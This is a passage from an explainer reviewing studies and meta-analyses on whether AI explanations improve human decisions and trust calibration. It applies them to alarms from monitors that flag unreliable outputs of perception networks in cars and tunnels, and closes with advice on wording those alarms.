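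The average error was 23.5 days when participants worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when explanations were added. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. Six people improved and four got worse, with individual results ranging from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6. The average gain of about 1.4 days was about the same size as its standard error, so comparing each person's results with and without explanations doesn't show a clear effect either. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the gain.

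Two participants reacted to the explanations very differently. One went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98% after seeing the explanations, and her error fell by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% agreement to 69%, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and had an error that rose by 4.4 days. People who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

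Participants in the study grew slightly more confident in their own estimates, but neither their stated trust in the model nor their reliance on it changed significantly. The study defines reliance as appropriate when a person moves toward a model estimate that is closer to the truth than her own, or does not move toward one that is further away. This happened in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, which is not a significant difference. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to copy its estimates. However, they had no training in judging age by eye, and ten people are too few to settle much.

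People with more relevant knowledge may be harder to persuade. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) asked 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity to decide which internet domains to block as malicious. Participants reported lower trust after working with explanations, which neither made the task feel more demanding nor improved performance. Their comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing where the AI's boundaries lay made them less sure of it. Lower trust can be a success if the system deserves less trust, but decisions should then improve.

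The clearest positive evidence comes from three experiments by Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, described in *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*. Participants used a fictitious phone app to decide whether a mushroom was safe to pick. The app named the likely species from a photograph and was sometimes wrong. In the first experiment, with 410 people online, some participants also saw the most similar training photograph for each likely species and a heatmap of the regions that mattered to the prediction. They made significantly more correct decisions than those who saw only the predictions. A general lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect.

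The team repeated the test with 328 visitors to an arts festival, who searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms. They found the gain in correct decisions again but did not reproduce some of the earlier results on stated trust, which is a good reason to prefer measures of behaviour to questionnaires. A third experiment, with 501 people, tested the explanations one at a time. Similar photographs helped most overall, and they worked especially well when they looked right beside a correct prediction or wrong beside an incorrect one.

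Most festival visitors who saw the heatmaps told the team that they had looked mainly at the photographs, and anyone can compare two photographs of mushrooms. For the engineer, this favors showing similar training images, as STOOD-X does, over a heatmap alone. The user has to be able to make the comparison, though. The sonographers' explanations also used similar images, and several sonographers found the matches baffling.

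### What the pooled results say

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. It expresses effects in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared. People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with an AI and its explanations than with no help, but only 0.09 better than with the same AI without explanations. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the AI and its explanation would add about 5 points, and the explanation would account for less than one of them.

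Even that may be too generous, because the weakest studies reported the largest benefits.

| Risk of bias in the study | Gain from adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average gain was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15. An earlier analysis of nine articles found a similarly small effect. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it pointed to features, showed examples or gave counterfactuals. But results varied considerably between studies, so explanations could still produce real gains in some settings. The mushroom experiments may be one example, and *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports another positive result.

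Results for stated trust are more favorable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Two thirds of the studies used questionnaires, and the analysis doesn't show whether the extra trust went to systems that deserved it.

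A study of skin cancer diagnosis suggests that explanations may not give users justified trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' stated trust in the AI's decisions rose by 17.5% when they saw explanations. The display also showed how confident the AI was, yet the average trust score was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. If the AI's confidence was any guide to its accuracy, clinicians should have trusted the low-confidence predictions less.

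Explanations had opposing effects within each of two other recent experiments. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that interfaces with explanations improved people's understanding and trust, which partly explained why people also over-relied on the AI more. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a price classification task and found that explanations directly reduced harmful use of the AI's advice but also raised trust in its competence. If such effects partly cancel out, that would help explain the small averages in the pooled data.

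### When an explanation helps

Applied to alarms, the argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that an engineer should check an alarm only when checking takes less time than she would waste, on average, by accepting it unchecked. In an invented example, four alarms in ten are false and acting on a false one wastes ten minutes, so accepting an alarm unchecked wastes four minutes on average. If she can check only by watching five minutes of video, she saves time by accepting every alarm, so her over-reliance is sensible. An explanation that lets her check in 30 seconds makes checking worthwhile, provided the check is accurate.

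By the same arithmetic, reviewers gain little from checking the alarms of a very reliable monitor. If only one alarm in 20 is false, accepting alarms without checking wastes 30 seconds on average, and even the quick check saves no time. People who review a good monitor will therefore tend to stop checking, however clear the explanations are. A review step that depends on their vigilance needs other support, such as a second reviewer for a random sample of alarms.

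Showing uncertainty should also help people decide where to spend their effort, but experiments have had mixed results. The review *Who Is the Surgeon Now* argues that clinicians need to know when not to trust an output, and that this may matter more than explaining it afterwards. Confidence scores worked well in the study by Bansal and colleagues, but the clinicians diagnosing skin cancer trusted low-confidence predictions as much as others, and Raees and Papangelis list displaying uncertainty among the measures that had no effect. Displaying uncertainty may not be enough unless users are also told what they can do about it.

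Knowledge of a field helps people use an explanation when it is in that field's terms. A tunnel operator, for example, can check "water on the lens" from experience, but not "dimension 2 is high". Jacovi and colleagues point out that people gain trust from an explanation only if they understand it and already have an idea of what good reasoning looks like for the task. The security staff had such an idea, but explanations that didn't match it lowered their trust without improving their decisions.

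Working conditions also affect whether trust is justified. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies, of which 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Relevant explanations, signals of confidence and feedback on the system's performance influenced how well it matched. Three of the 11 still showed signs of over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

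### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, respond to them slowly or switch them off. This alarm fatigue is the most obvious way for a monitor to fail after passing every technical test. The risk is high in the fleet example, where only about one alarm in six is true.

Explanations can increase an engineer's workload. Reading the explanations of the fleet's 5,900 daily alarms, at 30 seconds each, would take her 49 hours. If software first sorted the alarms into 40 groups and she read five explanations from each, she would need 100 minutes. A University at Buffalo article, *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, describes a similar problem among security analysts, whose AI tools reduce the work of handling alerts but add the work of judging the AI's explanations.

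*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports experiments in which participants investigated simulated attacks with a tool that ranked alerts. Small changes in how explanations were phrased, and in how often the tool gave high-confidence alerts, pushed people toward over-reliance or lasting skepticism. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) write in *Too Much to Trust?* that the right level and format of explanation for such fast, high-stakes work remains underexplored.

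An explanation alone probably cannot cure alarm fatigue, because the user still has to notice and read it. Fewer false alarms would help more. The carmaker can show one message for ten seconds of glare instead of one for each of 300 frames. It can also use the explanations given to engineers to find and remove common causes of false alarms, which helps the driver even though he never sees those explanations.

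### From explained predictions to explained alarms

Nearly all of this evidence concerns explanations of a system's answer, such as a species or a diagnosis. Experiments that test explanations of why a monitor flagged another network's answer as unreliable are hard to find. The security studies come fairly close, since an intrusion alert is an alarm, but it warns about an attacker rather than a fault in another AI.

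Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, studied explanations of a network's uncertainty, which are closer still to explanations of a monitor's alarms. Their 196 participants played entrepreneurs choosing a network to read handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures. The other also saw a map of the whole dataset, colored by how certain the network was, with examples of digits it was certain or uncertain about. The second group compared two networks with the same stated accuracy, one uncertain about badly written digits, as it should be, and the other uncertain about clear ones.

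Participants rated the sensible network 0.6 points higher on a six-point scale, about half a standard deviation. The map did not make them more satisfied or more trusting than the figures alone. The paper describes a rise in mistrust as statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some participants also reached the right answer for a doubtful reason. Of the 85 who said what had guided them, 36 had looked at how many points were uncertain, and only 29 at whether the individual labels made sense. Someone who simply prefers fewer uncertain points would also prefer an overconfident network.

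This shows that lay people can use a picture of uncertainty to compare two networks at leisure, but not how they would respond to a single alarm. Some of the other findings probably apply to alarms too, such as the importance of making advice easy to check and the large differences between people, because they concern how people use advice in general. The size of the effects is much less certain, for two reasons.

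First, the AI in the review-reading experiments was right 84% of the time, while alarms in the fleet example are right 16% of the time, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept everything would make 84 decisions in 100 correct in the experiments and only 16 in the fleet. Second, someone who over-relies on an alarm rejects a correct prediction rather than accepting a wrong one. The driver then loses his attention warnings for a while, which is usually less harmful than trusting a network that has misread him.

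Drivers also rely on the monitor when no alarm sounds, and experiments on predictions can't capture this side of trust. If clear, sensible explanations convince a driver that the monitor understands the camera, he may become less careful at those times, even though some errors trigger no alarm.

A carmaker could fill much of this gap with a driving simulator. One group of drivers would get a monitor whose alarms are 60% true and another group a monitor whose alarms are 30% true, with explanations for half of each group. The researchers would record how often drivers act on true and false alarms, and what they do when the network errs and the monitor raises no alarm. If drivers act on alarms less often when the monitor is less reliable, and explanations widen that difference, the explanations have helped to produce warranted trust. Engineers could do the same test at a desk, much as others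 have tried to find planted faults.

### What to show at the moment of an alarm

A message to a user should cover what is unreliable, why, what to do, and how often such alarms are right. The best wording depends on whether the user can use each part.

| Part of the message | Driver | Tunnel operator |
|---|---|---|
| What is unreliable | "Attention warnings are off." | "Stopped-vehicle detection unreliable in lane 2." |
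| Why | "Glare on your glasses." | "Water on camera 14." |
| What to do | "Don't wait for the chime." | "Check lane 2 on camera 15." |
| How often such alarms are right | On the screen when parked | "About 6 in 10 are right." |

The first line of the explanation should name the function that the user has lost. For the driver, this line is true even when the alarm is false, because the car has switched the warnings off either way, so he can act on it without judging the alarm. The operator has to judge the alarm, so she also needs to see immediately what share of alarms are true. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) similarly suggests short summaries for novices and urgent work, with fuller explanations for others.

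The reason shown for an alarm should fit on one line and come from a method that has passed the removal tests. If the cause is uncertain, the line should read "cause unknown", since a guess might send the operator to clean the wrong camera. A button can open details such as scores and similar images for anyone with time to look.

The instruction should describe the safe response, which may differ from the change that would stop the alarm. Taking off tinted glasses might stop the gaze monitor's alarm, but a driver who needs those glasses to see would be in more danger without them.

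The figure "about 6 in 10" has to come from labelled alarms of the same kind, because the share of true alarms may differ greatly between, for example, glare and water. The monitor's own score or p-value can't be used instead. If 12 of 20 labelled alarms were true, the real share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%.

One of the sonographers wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation she needed. Others may need more, or may ignore the accuracy figure, so the carmaker or tunnel company should test the message on the people who will receive it. After release, the system can record whether each operator opened the explanation and what she did next. Comparing those records with alarms labelled true or false would show whether people who read explanations dismiss more of the false alarms or just accept more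 alarms, true and false alike.
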